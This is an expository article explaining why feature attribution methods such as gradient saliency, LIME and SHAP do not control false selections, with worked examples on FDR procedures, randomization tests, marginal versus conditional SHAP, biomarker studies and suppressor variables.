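# Why saliency maps, LIME and SHAP do not control false selections, and the attempts to add that control

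## What a Type-I error is when features are selected

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model by giving each of its inputs, called features, an attribution score meant to express how important that input is. In medicine, a feature may be a blood measurement or the activity of a gene; in an image classifier, it may be a patch of pixels. Gradient saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. Their scores may concern a single prediction or a whole dataset. People usually then apply a selection rule, such as keeping the ten highest scores or everything above a threshold, and treat the selected features as the ones that matter.

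Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, describe an oncologist who uses a model that recommends a treatment from a tumour's sequencing data and lists genes to explain the recommendation. The oncologist looks up the genes in the research literature. If the list includes genes that did not affect the recommendation, she may conclude that the model was wrong about the patient. Worse, she may believe that the model has found cancer-driving genes that it does not use.

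Biologists face the same problem with larger lists. *The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual routine, which is to fit a model, check that it predicts well on held-out data, rank the features by some heuristic and report the top ones as discoveries. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) shows how fragile the outcome can be. It reconstructs one published biomarker workflow and refits it on 20 resampled versions of the workflow's patient cohort. None of the 50 genes that the averaged explanation would report appeared in the lists of all 20 refits, and the most similar list contained only 23 of them.

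That result is alarming, but it does not show how many of the selected genes are errors. Gene expression levels are correlated, so two different lists may both consist of relevant genes. Many of the selected genes may also be irrelevant even if the list is the same every time. Counting errors requires a definition of "irrelevant".

### Null hypotheses and p-values

A null hypothesis states exactly what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant, and a null feature is one for which that statement is true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type-I error, which here means selecting a null feature. The opposite mistake is missing a non-null feature. A procedure's power measures how well it avoids this mistake, and is the expected share of non-null features that it selects. A rule that selects nothing makes no Type-I errors but has no power, so a bound on Type-I errors should be judged together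 with power.

Most statistical selection rules work through p-values. A p-value is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the data, that tends to be small when the null hypothesis is false. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, give the standard condition for calling it valid: when the null hypothesis is true,

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1.

With a valid p-value, the rule "select the feature if p ≤ 0.05" picks any given null feature at most one time in twenty.

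Software can print p-values that lack this property. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features, in which the outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any feature. The textbook p-value for a null feature was at or below 0.05 in about 17% of the runs instead of 5%. In a second setting, where some of the other features mattered, the null feature's p-value was at or below 0.001 more than twenty times as often as it should have been.

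No cut-off on attribution scores comes with a known, or even a nominal, rate of false selections. Teneggi and colleagues imagine a patient for whom a diagnostic model's explanation gives age a score of 0.30, blood pressure 0.15, weight 0.35 and height 0.20. Reporting only weight probably leaves out something the clinician needs, but if all four are reported, she learns nothing about how the model reached its decision.

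### Many features at once

Suppose a dataset has 100 features, 90 of them null, and an analyst tests each one at the 0.05 level with an exact p-value. The expected number of false selections is 90 × 0.05 = 4.5. If the analyst also selects eight of the ten real features, the list has about 12.5 entries, and more than a third of them are errors, even though each test has a Type-I error rate of 0.05.

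Keeping the ten highest-scoring features is worse in one respect, because it selects ten features regardless of the evidence. If all 100 features were null, all ten selections would be false.

Two error rates describe the list as a whole. Let V be the number of null features selected and R the total number selected. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is P(V ≥ 1), the probability of at least one Type-I error. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, which counts as 0 if the list is empty. In the example, if the 90 null tests are independent, the FWER is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%.

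The simplest way to bound the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. At 0.05/100 = 0.0005 per feature, the expected number of false selections is at most 90 × 0.0005 = 0.045. The probability of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors, so the FWER stays below 0.05 however the tests depend on each other. The correction lowers power, since a real feature is now selected only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less.

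Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced the FDR in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* for cases where controlling the FWER is too strict. A laboratory that will follow up every selected gene can tolerate a few false leads if they are a small share of the genes selected. When every feature is null, the two rates are equal because any selection is false. Otherwise, the FDR is no larger than the FWER, so controlling the FDR instead can allow more selections.

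Their procedure takes a target rate q and works as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with q × i/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below that limit.
4. Select the features with the i smallest p-values.

Benjamini and Hochberg's own example is a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, with 15 comparisons of what happened after treatment began. The arithmetic would be the same for 15 genes. With q = 0.05 the comparison runs like this:

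| Rank i | p-value | Limit 0.05 × i/15 | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | no |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | no |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | no |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | no |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | no |
| 10 to 15 | 0.3240 to 1.000 | 0.0333 to 0.0500 | no |

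The procedure rejects four null hypotheses. Testing each at 0.05 without correction would reject nine, and Bonferroni, with its threshold of 0.0033, rejects three. The fourth hypothesis, which Bonferroni does not reject, concerns the difference in deaths.

The limits come from estimating the share of false selections at each cut-off. If the analyst selects everything with a p-value up to 0.0095, the expected number of false selections among 15 tests is at most 15 × 0.0095, or about 0.14. Dividing that by the four selections gives an estimated share of 3.6%. Raising the cut-off to 0.0201 adds a fifth selection but increases the estimate to 6.0%, which is over the target. The procedure uses the largest cut-off whose estimate stays within q.

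Benjamini and Hochberg proved the bound for independent tests, and it also holds under certain kinds of positive dependence. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure covers arbitrary dependence by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 15 tests the divisor is about 3.3, and the mortality result is again not significant.

Dependence between tests matters a good deal for genes. Candès and colleagues point out that the FDR is an average over repetitions of the study, and that correlated tests can make the share of errors in any one list vary widely around that average. A procedure may select nothing in most repetitions, and the lists it does return may have a share of errors far above the nominal rate.

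### Irrelevant to what?

All of these quantities depend on the null hypothesis, and three null hypotheses recur in work on attribution. Here Xⱼ denotes the feature in question, X₋ⱼ all the other features, and Y the outcome.

- The **marginal null** holds when Xⱼ is statistically independent of Y: knowing the feature alone does not change the probabilities of the outcome.
- The **conditional null** holds when Xⱼ is independent of Y once X₋ⱼ is known, so that the feature adds nothing to the others.
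- The **model null** concerns a fitted model f and not the outcome. It holds when replacing the feature's value with a random draw leaves the distribution of the model's output unchanged.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, which is a marginal question. She also wants to know whether she must measure a particular biomarker when she already has the rest, which is a conditional question.

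A feature can satisfy the marginal null but violate the conditional null, or the reverse. Let X₁ and X₂ be two fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 when they differ. Neither coin alone carries information about Y, so both satisfy the marginal null, but together they determine Y, so both violate the conditional null. For the reverse case, let Y equal X₁ and let X₂ be a noisy copy of X₁. X₂ violates the marginal null because it is associated with Y, but satisfies the conditional null because it adds nothing once X₁ is known.

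The model null can be false for a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome in both other senses. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on simulated data in which X₁ and a near-copy of it, X₂, had nothing to do with Y. The fitted model still contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts cancel almost exactly on ordinary data, but if x₁ is replaced with an unrelated draw, they no longer cancel and the output changes. Whether selecting X₁ is a mistake therefore depends on whether the claim is about the model or about Y. As Tansey and colleagues note, a poor model may use a feature that is independent of the true label, and a correct account of that model should include it.

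Models need a separate null because, as Burns and colleagues explain, a test of whether a feature is conditionally independent of the model's output would select practically every feature. A neural network's output is a deterministic function of all its inputs, so almost any change to an input shifts the output, if only slightly, which makes the conditional null false. Comparing distributions of outputs avoids this problem but can miss changes in individual predictions. For example, a perfect model of the two coins outputs 0 and 1 equally often, both before and after someone replaces the first coin with a fresh flip. The model null is therefore true of that coin, even though half of the predictions change.

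Duplicated features are also a problem, as *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows with two identical features, X₁ = X₂, and the outcome Y = ½X₁ + ½X₂. Each feature is redundant given the other, so both satisfy the conditional null, and a procedure that tested this null without error would select neither, even though the pair determines Y. If the function ½x₁ + ½x₂ is treated as a model, whether the model null holds depends on how X₁ is redrawn. Drawing X₁ independently of X₂ halves the variance of the output, so the model null fails. Drawing X₁ from its distribution given X₂ returns its original value, so the model null holds.

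Candès and colleagues define a null feature by the conditional null, and argue against using the marginal null just because it is easier to test. When a few influential genes are correlated with many genes that have no influence of their own, marginal testing reports the latter as discoveries. Geneticists reasonably reply that these discoveries are still useful, because such genes usually lie near an influential one on the genome. Candès and colleagues agree, but object that the discoveries are then regions, while the FDR is still calculated over single positions and can be badly misleading.

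### What varies from one repetition to the next

An error rate is a frequency over repetitions, so defining one also requires specifying what is repeated. Four things can vary from one attribution score to the next.

**The training data.** Another sample of patients yields another model. Bensmail's 20 refits show how far this alone can move a gene list.

The features a saliency map selects can depend on the training run, because neural networks start from random weights and training often shuffles the data at random. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports an extreme case from molecular data on heat-stressed corals. Gradient saliency chose more similar feature subsets when the training samples changed but the initial weights stayed the same than when only the random seed changed. The ranking depended mainly on the initial weights. Thirteen samples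 are very few, and the relative influence of weights and samples may well differ in larger studies.

A feature's importance score depends on which inputs are explained. Its score for one patient may not hold for another, and its score for a whole dataset is an average over the inputs the analyst chose to explain. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after one feature's values are shuffled. In *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023), the choice of inputs contributed more variance to this score than the random shuffles did.

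Many explanation methods use Monte Carlo sampling to approximate an average over many terms, so their results can change from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same trained credit model and the same rejected applicant. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings status, checking account status and credit history in the second. The model made the same confident prediction both times. Across their datasets, disagreement generally came more from retraining the model when data were scarce, and more from SHAP's random sampling when data were plentiful.

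A guarantee covers only the sources of randomness it accounts for. *Confident Feature Ranking* states that its framework quantifies one source at a time. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes explaining a fixed model, where only Monte Carlo error matters, from explaining the learning procedure, where variation between fitted models also matters. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reviewed the tests for permutation importance that existed at the time. Those tests assumed a fixed model, so they did not account for variation between fitted models.

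The narrower guarantee is enough for auditing one deployed model. A biologist needs more, because a model trained on the next cohort may rank other genes first. Drawing more Monte Carlo samples makes the current model's score more precise but does not prevent this.

### Building a p-value by redrawing a feature

For a complicated model nobody can write down the distribution that a feature's score would have under the null hypothesis. Candès and colleagues proposed a way to simulate it, the conditional randomization test. It tests the conditional null and requires knowledge of the distribution of Xⱼ given the other features. In outline:

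1. Choose a statistic T that measures the importance of feature j, with large values meaning more important, and compute it on the real data.
2. Redraw the column of values for feature j from its distribution given the other features, without looking at the outcome. Leave everything else as it is.
3. Compute the statistic again on the altered data, and call it T⁽ᵏ⁾.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K redraws.
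5. Compute p = (1 + number of redraws with T⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ T) / (K + 1).

Suppose K = 19 and two of the redrawn versions of a gene score at least as high as the real one. Then p = (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15, which is weak evidence.

The p-value is valid for any choice of T, though a poor choice reduces power. If the conditional null is true, the outcome is independent of Xⱼ given the other features. The real column and the K redrawn columns therefore all have the same distribution given those features and the outcome, so the real statistic is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1. For p to be at or below r/(K + 1), the real statistic must rank among the top r, which happens with probability at most r/(K + 1).

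The added 1 counts the real data, which are ranked along with the redraws. Without it, a null gene would get p = 0 whenever it beat all 19 redraws, which happens about one time in twenty. With it, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so K must be at least 19 to reach 0.05. With 18 redraws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053.

Testing many features quickly raises the number of redraws needed. A Bonferroni limit of 0.0005 for 100 features needs at least 1,999 redraws per feature. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient when it selects many features. With ten selections among 100 features, the limit is 0.005, which 199 redraws can reach. If every redraw means fitting the model again, even this soon becomes impractical, and Candès and colleagues focused mostly on knockoffs, synthetic copies of all the features that require only one fit. Tansey and colleagues'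 holdout randomization test keeps the redraws but fits the model only once. It uses the model's prediction error on held-out data as the statistic, and a low error counts as a high score.

The assumption about the features is harder to avoid. Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that no test of conditional independence can work without some assumption about the joint distribution of features and outcome, and Tansey and colleagues accept that this applies to their own test. The required distribution is sometimes known, as in genetic crossing experiments, where the experimenter controls it. In other cases, there is plenty of data without outcomes from which to estimate it, but an error in the estimate can still produce too many small p-values for null features and so push the error rate above the bound. Tansey and colleagues try to guard against this by fitting the feature distribution to several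 resampled datasets and weighting each comparison pessimistically, which reduces power when the fits disagree.

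## How gradient, LIME and SHAP scores are computed and used to select features

An invented model with three inputs is enough to show how the main attribution methods differ. It computes a risk score from three gene mutations, each coded as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0.6x₁ + x₂x₃

The first mutation always adds 0.6 to the patient's score. The second and third add 1 if the patient has both, and nothing otherwise. A patient with all three has a score of 1.6, and the methods give different answers about which mutation matters most.

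### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. The attribution score of feature j is the size of its gradient at the input in question:

score of feature j = |∂f/∂xⱼ|

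Simonyan and colleagues begin their argument with a linear model, whose weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradients are the weights of that function. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per colour channel, and the method keeps the largest. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

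For the patient with all three mutations, the gradients are 0.6, 1 and 1, so the second and third mutations tie for the highest score. For a patient with only the first two, the gradients are 0.6, 0 and 1. The third mutation now scores highest, even though the patient does not have it, because adding it would raise the output most.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that produced the entire prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though x is the only input.

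Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

score of feature j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient of the one-input network is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

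The gradient for x₂ equals x₃, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line from a baseline of no mutations, so it averages 0.5. The three mutations therefore score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first now ranks highest.

The scores depend on the baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using an all-black image. Any pixel that is black in the input then has xⱼ − x′ⱼ = 0 and scores exactly zero, even if the classifier relies on it.

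### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no gradients and works with any model that produces outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make perturbed copies by removing random parts, and run the model on each copy.
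3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g with at most K non-zero coefficients, choosing them to make Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² small.

The coefficients of g are the scores. Suppose LIME tries each of the eight combinations of the three mutations once, with no limit on K, and D² is the number of mutations removed. The first mutation gets 0.6 for any σ. The other two each get 1/(1 + a), where a = exp(−1/σ²) is the factor by which the weight falls with each removal. For the same patient and model, these two mutations rank below the first when σ = 3, with scores of 0.53, and above it when σ = 1, with scores of 0.73.

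LIME usually cannot try every combination, so the random choice of copies also affects the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because distant copies receive little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Whether a selection is false depends on which null hypothesis it is meant to reject, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one of its predictions, LIME selected the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The selection was correct about the classifier and usefully exposed a flaw in the dataset, but it was wrong about what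 distinguishes atheist writing.

### SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Here the participants are features and the proceeds are the model's output. For every coalition S of the other features, the method compares the output v(S), with only the coalition known, to the output when feature j is known as well. The score is a weighted average of these differences. With d features in total it is

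φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weights amount to revealing the features in random order and averaging what j adds when its turn comes.

For the second mutation, if an unknown mutation counts as absent, the calculation is:

| Coalition S | Weight | v(S) | v(S) with x₂ added | Difference |
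|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |

The weighted average is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5. The third mutation also gets 0.5 and the first gets 0.6, the same scores as with integrated gradients. The two methods can disagree, though. If a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

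Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The theorem shows how to divide the output once every v(S) is fixed. It does not cover sampling error or whether a feature has any relation to the outcome, although people sometimes take it as a reason to trust high SHAP scores.

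They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the hand-chosen weights are replaced by

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. This version is called Kernel SHAP. With 30 features there are already more than a billion coalitions, so in practice it uses a random sample of them.

### Marginal or conditional SHAP

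In the mutation example, an unknown feature was simply set to 0. SHAP usually averages the output over possible values of the unknown features, and there are two common ways to draw them. Marginal SHAP draws them from their overall distribution in the data, regardless of the known values. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution among cases that share the known values:

- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
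- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independent features to make the computation easier. This assumption turns the conditional version into the marginal one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two agree only when the features are independent.

The difference can be large enough to change a selection. For example, the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ might use two blood measurements, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. For a patient with a value of 1 on both, the output is 4. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP score is its weight times its distance from its mean, so the scores are 3 and 1.

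For conditional SHAP, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ = 1 is 0.8, so v({1}) = 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. Similarly, v({2}) = 3 × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. The first measurement therefore adds 3.8 if it comes first and 4 − 3.4 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 2.2. The second measurement's score is 1.8. A cut-off of 1.5 would select one measurement under marginal SHAP and both under conditional SHAP.

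*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional SHAP, objects that marginal sampling runs the model on implausible inputs, such as a high value of one measurement with a very low value of the other. Such cases are absent from the training data, and the model's output for them has little practical relevance. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal sampling on causal grounds. They argue that dropping a feature means intervening on the model's inputs, which calls for the marginal distribution, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP by using the conditional distribution are mistaken. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that conditional SHAP can also give a non-zero score to a feature that the model does not use.

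*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and notes that conditional sampling adds error from estimating the feature distribution. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) favours conditional scores for finding which features carry information about the prediction, but does not regard the choice as settled. In practice, the software's default often determines which is used. That default is marginal sampling in Kernel SHAP and in recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees.

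An auditor who wants to know how a deployed model responds to its inputs has good reason to prefer marginal SHAP. A biologist may prefer conditional SHAP, but despite its name it does not test the conditional null. Its score averages what a feature adds to different sets of known features, including sets with few or no features, so a feature can score high even if it is redundant given all the others.

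### From scores to a list

A cut-off of 0.55 has very different results for the patient with three mutations, depending on the method:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Selected at 0.55 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | all three |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | x₁ |
| LIME, σ = 3 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.53 | x₁ |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.73 | all three |
| SHAP, unknown mutations set to 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | x₁ |

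Keeping a fixed number of features avoids the problem of scale but not the differences in ranking. LIME does this with K, which limits the number of features in an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for images and suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle. This is a sensible way to set the length of an explanation, but it doesn't take into account how many features are relevant.

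To locate an object in an image, Simonyan and colleagues took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a first guess, then used a segmentation algorithm to work out the object's outline from the colours. This rule selects pixels from every image, even one in which the network has recognised nothing. A few wrong pixels do little harm here because the segmentation step can correct them, whereas a published list of genes has no such step to correct a wrong gene.

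For a whole dataset, the usual score is the mean absolute SHAP value:

Iⱼ = (1/n) × Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|, summed over n cases

Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, even when they come from noise. Suppose a linear model is fitted to data in which a normally distributed feature with standard deviation 1 has no relation to the outcome. The fitted model will still give the feature some small weight w by chance. The feature's mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.8 × |w|, which is above zero unless w is exactly zero. Computing SHAP values for more patients makes the estimate of this mean more precise but does not make the mean smaller.

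Correlated features also make selection harder. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino simulated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features whose true effects they knew. They fitted four kinds of model and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, repeating the exercise 500 times. The rankings were close to the truth when the features were independent, but the typical rank correlation with the truth fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when the features were correlated, even at a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. Features with little or no effect often moved into the top ranks, and some of the three strongest dropped out of the top ten. The experiment does not separate errors in the fitted models from errors in the explanations, but both can affect which features a user selects.

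### Three published selections

Madakkatel, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Combining machine learning and conventional statistical approaches for risk factor discovery*, searched for predictors of death among 502,506 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. They trained a model of many small decision trees on 11,639 predictors, computed each one's mean absolute SHAP value, and rescaled the values to sum to 100%. They kept every predictor with a share of at least 0.05%, about six times the average share. The abstract gives this cut-off as 0.05, which is a percentage of total importance, not a significance level.

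The cut-off left 218 predictors, or 193 after removing near-duplicates. Madakkatel and colleagues call it arbitrary and say they chose it pragmatically, to include possibly interesting predictors while keeping the number manageable and not losing much predictive accuracy. The smaller model predicted deaths as well as the full one.

After the SHAP ranking, the researchers tested each of the 193 predictors in a standard survival model, adjusted for age, sex, deprivation, assessment centre and month of birth. They then applied an FDR correction to limit false selections. They ran these tests on a fifth of the participants, whose data had not been used in the ranking, so the ranking could not bias the p-values. Of the 193 predictors, 166 were still associated with death after adjustment, 19 were associated only before adjustment, and eight, including handedness and cheese intake, were associated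 in neither analysis.

The 27 unconfirmed predictors are not necessarily errors, because the survival models tested for straight-line effects and the tree model could also detect other kinds. Tea drinking, for example, had a clearly curved relation with mortality. The case for some of the other predictors is less convincing. Madakkatel and colleagues searched for interactions between unconfirmed predictors and the rest of the list, and reported one between acid reflux and high blood pressure (p = 0.02). If they paired acid reflux with all 192 other predictors, chance alone would produce about four p-values that small.

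They also considered skipping the SHAP screening and applying a Bonferroni correction for all 11,639 predictors, which would have left 133. They rejected this as too conservative because it missed well-known risk factors such as body mass index. The statistical basis for the FDR-corrected list comes from the survival models, and the SHAP cut-off only decided which predictors entered those models.

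Kollampallath Radhakrishnan, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based identification of proteomic markers in colorectal cancer*, corrected for multiple testing before they computed SHAP scores. They compared blood proteins in 269 UK Biobank participants with colorectal cancer and 240 without, and found 159 that differed at an FDR of 0.05. They then trained three models on these proteins, listed the 50 with the highest SHAP scores in each model, and kept the 25 that were in all three lists.

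An FDR of 0.05 for 159 proteins allows about eight false ones on average. It does not limit how many of those are among the 25, so the guarantee does not carry over to the shorter list. Agreement between the models is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because all three learned from the same participants and could have picked up the same noise. The overlap of 25 is still well above chance, since three random choices of 50 from 159 would share about five proteins.

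A second analysis used only the 98 proteins also measured in a separate validation dataset. The three top-50 lists shared 29 proteins, compared with about 13 expected by chance. None of the four proteins that were significant in the validation dataset was among the 159, and the models from the first analysis did about as well on that dataset as guessing, or worse. But it included only 13 patients and 20 controls, so it could easily have missed real markers.

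In *Multi-Platform Transcriptomic Classification of LUAD Driver Mutation Subtypes via Heterogeneous Ensemble Learning* (October 2026), Kervancı and Özsert Yiğit tried to infer a lung tumour's mutation type from its gene expression. Using data from 774 tumours, they took the 2,000 most variable genes, ranked them by mean absolute SHAP value and kept the top 500, without controlling an error rate for the selection.

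Kervancı and Özsert Yiğit's safeguards concern prediction. They kept training and test data apart for most steps, disclosed the exceptions, and tested the classifier on 508 tumours from another source. When they skipped the SHAP selection and used all 2,000 genes, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by only 0.018. They read this as evidence that the selection adds predictive value. But including the 1,500 lower-ranked genes barely affected performance, so good performance cannot show that the 500 selected genes are free of irrelevant ones. The study reports FDR values for biological pathways that are over-represented among the top 100 genes, but not for the genes themselves.

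This may be acceptable for a classifier, since a few hundred useless genes do little harm if the predictions are still accurate. It matters more when the paper then describes the selected genes as biologically coherent signatures.

### Why these rules are not tests

Geneticists routinely correct p-values for the number of tests, but Watson (2021), in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, found that methods for explaining models largely lack this kind of error control. He suggests that the field of model explanation grew out of a tradition concerned with prediction rather than inference. He notes that researchers in the genomic studies he reviewed had to investigate SHAP-selected features further to confirm their role.

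A rule such as "keep the top 500 genes" does not specify a null hypothesis, and a high score does not show whether the marginal, conditional or model null is false. A suppressor variable can get a high score even if it is not associated with the disease.

A p-value requires both a null hypothesis and the distribution of the score under it. That distribution depends on the model, the sample size, the correlations between features and settings such as LIME's σ, so a score of 0.02 may be unusually large in one study and within the noise in another. Redrawing a feature's values can simulate the distribution, but standard attribution software computes the score only for the real data. Confidence intervals are scarce too. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two packages for conditional Shapley scores provide no confidence intervals with established coverage.

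Without that knowledge, no cut-off corresponds to a known error rate, and a high score is even weaker evidence when many features are compared. Suppose 1,000 null features receive weights drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The largest weight will typically be about five times the median in absolute value, so a null feature may appear clearly important on a bar chart.

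Computing p-values afterwards does not fix this if they come from the same data. Suppose that 1,000 genes are all null and that attribution scores rank them in roughly the same order as their p-values. The ten smallest p-values will typically be close to 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.010. If an analyst keeps only those ten genes and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 0.05, the limit for the tenth is 0.05, so all ten pass, and all ten are false selections. If the analyst had counted all 1,000 tests, the limit for the tenth would have been 0.0005, and the procedure would usually have selected nothing. Testing on held-out participants, as in the mortality study, avoids the problem but leaves fewer people for each step. Corrections that allow both steps to use the same data require an exact description of how the features were selected.

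## Variables unrelated to the outcome that receive high scores

Suppressor variables are features unrelated to the outcome that improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a high reading is stronger evidence of the disease in a young patient than in an old one. A model that is given the patient's age can correct for this and diagnose more accurately, even though age alone gives no information about who is ill. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) introduce suppressor variables with a similar example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that in an image, a patch of background that reflects the lighting can also be a suppressor variable.

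A suppressor keeps its weight however much training data there is, because the best possible model uses it. This makes suppressors a different problem from useless features, which get small weights by chance in a fitted model that shrink as the data grow.

### The two-feature example

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The class Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

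x₁ = Y + h₁

x₂ = h₂

The noise terms h₁ and h₂ are independent of Y and normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The second feature therefore contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first.

A linear classifier adds up the weighted features and predicts class 1 if the sum is positive. Only the ratio of the weights affects its decisions, so the first weight can be set to 1 and the second called k:

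x₁ + kx₂ = Y + (h₁ + kh₂)

Changing k leaves the class signal as it is and affects only the noise. The best k is the one that makes the variance of the noise smallest:

Var(h₁ + kh₂) = s₁² + 2kcs₁s₂ + k²s₂²

The derivative with respect to k is 2cs₁s₂ + 2ks₂². Setting it to zero gives

w₂/w₁ = k = −c × s₁/s₂

and leaves a noise variance of s₁²(1 − c²). A non-linear classifier could not do better, because the best boundary between two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix and equal probability is a straight line.

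With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of x₂'s weight to x₁'s is −0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about −1.01. The best classifier is therefore f = x₁ − 1.01x₂. The weight on x₂ is larger in magnitude, although x₂ is unrelated to the class. Including x₂ raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%. In another example from Wilming and colleagues, with variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, x₂'s weight is more than twice that of x₁.

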